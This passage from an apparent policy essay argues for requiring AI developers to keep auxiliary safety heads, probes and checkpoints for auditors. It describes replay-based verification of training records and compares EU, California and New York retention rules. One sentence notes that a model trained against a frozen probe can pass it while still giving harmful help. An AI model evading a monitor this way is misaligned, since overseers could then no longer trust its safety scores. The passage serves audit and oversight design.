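One objection to requiring developers to keep these components is that an old head may give false assurance. A head and backbone trained together may have adapted to each other, a head can reach a low loss without using any information from the backbone, and later fine-tuning can change the threshold a saved probe needs. A developer might run the old head on the new model, get a reassuring score and check no further. This is a good argument against accepting the score as evidence about the current model, but a weaker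 one against keeping the head, because an auditor can find these faults with the head, the checkpoint and labels, but not with the developer's old report alone.

Security is a more serious concern, and it lasts as long as the developer keeps the components. A kept checkpoint may come from before the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, in which case its theft would be more dangerous than theft of the released model. The labelled data may include harmful instructions or users' private messages. A thief could also learn from a probe what the developer monitors, and a model trained against a frozen probe can pass it while still giving harmful help. Companies also have trade secrets to protect.

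Developers could be required to keep records without having to publish them or send them out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises, on monitored devices, or in "clean rooms" like those companies use to examine each other's confidential records before a merger. They also describe software that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, though so far Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems not in commercial use. These measures reduce the risk from auditors, but not the risk of someone breaking into the developer's archive. A developer could limit that risk by keeping few checkpoints, storing them offline and deleting them after a fixed period.

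A duty could also discourage developers from using readable components. If training with a harmfulness head creates years of obligations and training without one creates none, a cautious legal department may prefer to train without one. The size of this effect is unknown, but it would probably be weakest for a duty to disclose and strongest for a duty to train a comparison model or to deploy with the head attached. A regulator could reduce this effect by requiring every developer to keep a few training checkpoints, whether or not they contain a head.

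Another way to limit the burden is to tie the duty to the developer's own claims. A developer who cited a head's score as evidence of safety would have to keep everything needed to reproduce it, and one who credited the head with improving the model would also have to supply a comparison. A developer who made no such claim would only have to disclose that the head existed. Some developers might then avoid citing their heads, but they would lose the benefit of citing them, which seems fair. Auditors would get most of what a broader duty would give them, with a much smaller burden. The main weakness is that a developer could leave a component out of the disclosure.

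### Checking that the records are genuine

A developer under investigation could also hand over a head fitted afterwards or an edited training log. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a system for a similar problem, in which a client pays an outside company to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the company did the agreed work.

During training, the company records each step and saves a checkpoint every few steps. It also computes a cryptographic fingerprint of every record, so that any later change would show. When training ends, the company seals the whole sequence. The auditor waits until then to choose steps at random. For each one, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training from there, and compares the result with the record bit by bit.

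To repeat a training step, an auditor needs a checkpoint that contains the model's weights, the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. If the developer trained with an auxiliary head, the checkpoint must also include that head. The auditor needs the head's weights and the labels to compute the gradient of the auxiliary loss.

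The chance of catching a discrepancy depends on how many steps it affects. If k of N steps are wrong and the auditor checks s of them at random, the chance of choosing at least one wrong step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 200 steps and 10 checks, this is 5% for a single wrong step and 23% for five. An undisclosed auxiliary loss would usually be easier to catch because it would affect many steps. If a developer secretly applied one at every tenth step, 20 of the 200 steps would be wrong and ten checks would find at least one of them 66% of the time. If the loss applied at every step, one check would be enough. Replaying the steps between a checkpoint and the chosen step raises these chances further.

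Xia and colleagues tested the system on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a model with 7 billion parameters. They planted three errors: a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. A random audit of ten steps accepted the first seven it checked and rejected the eighth, where the recorded update size was zero and the replayed size was about 0.085. Two separate checks aimed at the other planted errors rejected those too. Training took 363 seconds, and the random audit took 145 seconds, although it stopped at the first failure, after replaying 34 steps.

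To save time, the auditor can check more often where the recorded loss or update size looks unusual. Xia and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, using enough checks to give at least a 90% chance of choosing a wrong step. When the learning rate was wrong at five steps, the targeted method needed 12 checks, compared with 37 for purely random choice, and shortened the audit by 49%. With ten such steps, it shortened the audit by 67%. But skipped updates did not look unusual, so the targeted method needed 46 checks and took 38% longer than random choice. The researchers set the numbers of checks knowing where the errors were, which a real auditor would not know.

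The method also slows the original training, by 13% to 50% for the 7-billion-parameter models, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of the slowdown comes from forcing the processors to give exactly the same result each time. The auditor also needs hardware and software that match the developer's. The tests covered short runs with small adapters and no auxiliary losses. Training a large model from scratch takes far more steps and much larger checkpoints, so the method is not yet practical for checking a frontier model's whole training history. It might suit a short, late phase in which a developer adds a readable head.

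A passed audit shows that the steps the auditor checked agree with the sealed records, but not that the data was good. If a developer had sealed wrong harmfulness labels, every step trained on them would still replay perfectly. The developer should also fingerprint the backbone separately from the head, because a single fingerprint of both would no longer match the model once the head is removed.

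Verification is also a reason to keep the old checkpoint and not just its recorded hidden states, although the recordings take up much less space. An auditor can use the checkpoint to recompute the hidden states, but without it has to trust the recordings. In Goyal and colleagues' second task, detectors had to notice that a response belonged to a different input. Their AUC was 0.50 when they saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction. With every layer visible, it rose to only about 0.69, averaged over data amounts and detector sizes. The models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, but the result suggests that an auditor should not expect to spot substituted recordings by inspection.

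### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to draw up technical documentation, and the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out one way to comply. A company that signs the code must document a model when it puts it on the market, keep earlier versions of the documentation until 10 years after that date, and protect them from unintended alteration. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, the documentation covers the model's architecture and the details of its training process, including the methods and the reasons for them. An auxiliary loss is part of a training process, so a thorough developer would mention it, but a general description could leave it out. The duty also covers documents and not model files, so a developer could describe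 a head in full and still delete its weights.

The EU's AI Office can request further information it needs for its tasks, so it could ask a developer about auxiliary components. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation measures if they meet certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. Outside auditors may therefore lack records for the models whose weights they can most easily obtain.

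Signing the code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will assume that signatories comply with the Act. However, under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Another part of the code, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, these providers must keep reports of serious incidents for at least five years and records of safety and risk management for at least ten. If a developer based a risk assessment on a head's score, the score would naturally belong in the risk management records, but it is less clear that the head's weights would.

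California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which is in force, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report with each new model that includes facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. If a developer redacts trade secrets or other sensitive material from a document it publishes under this law, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. This clause would therefore cover an auxiliary component only if the developer had described it in such a document and then redacted the description.

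New York's law originally had a broader retention clause. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to keep their safety protocols, with records of revisions, for as long as a model was deployed plus five years, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that version, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same five-year clause for redacted information as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' transparency report requirements as identical.

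| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, transparency chapter | In effect, voluntary | Earlier versions of the model's documentation | Until 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | In effect, voluntary, systemic-risk models only | Reports of serious incidents | At least 5 years |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | In effect, voluntary, systemic-risk models only | Records of safety and risk management | At least 10 years |
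| California, SB 53 | In force | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Enacted, in force from January 1, 2027 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |

Neither state's retention clause mentions heads, probes or training losses. Both laws define a "model weight" as a number in the model that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. An auxiliary head arguably falls outside that definition, because the deployed model computes its output without the head. Even if a court included it, the developer would have to protect the head while it existed but would not have to keep it, because the laws use the term in rules about theft and cybersecurity.

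Developers can still bind themselves to keep these components. Both states require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. If a developer promised in its framework to keep its safety probes for five years and then deleted them early, New York's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The developer could drop the promise by changing the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

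Other requirements are still proposals. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would add federal audit requirements, according to Goyal and colleagues. The assurance levels and access rights that Brundage and colleagues recommend have no legal force. Illinois has enacted a requirement for annual audits, which will check compliance with that state's law. An auditor may therefore have no grounds to ask for a deleted head unless the law or the developer's own commitments cover it.

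New York may be able to go further without passing another law. The New York State Senate's text creates an office that can make rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could plausibly require developers to disclose auxiliary components. It would be harder for the office to require them to keep the components' weights, since the additional requirements mentioned in the text concern reporting and publication.
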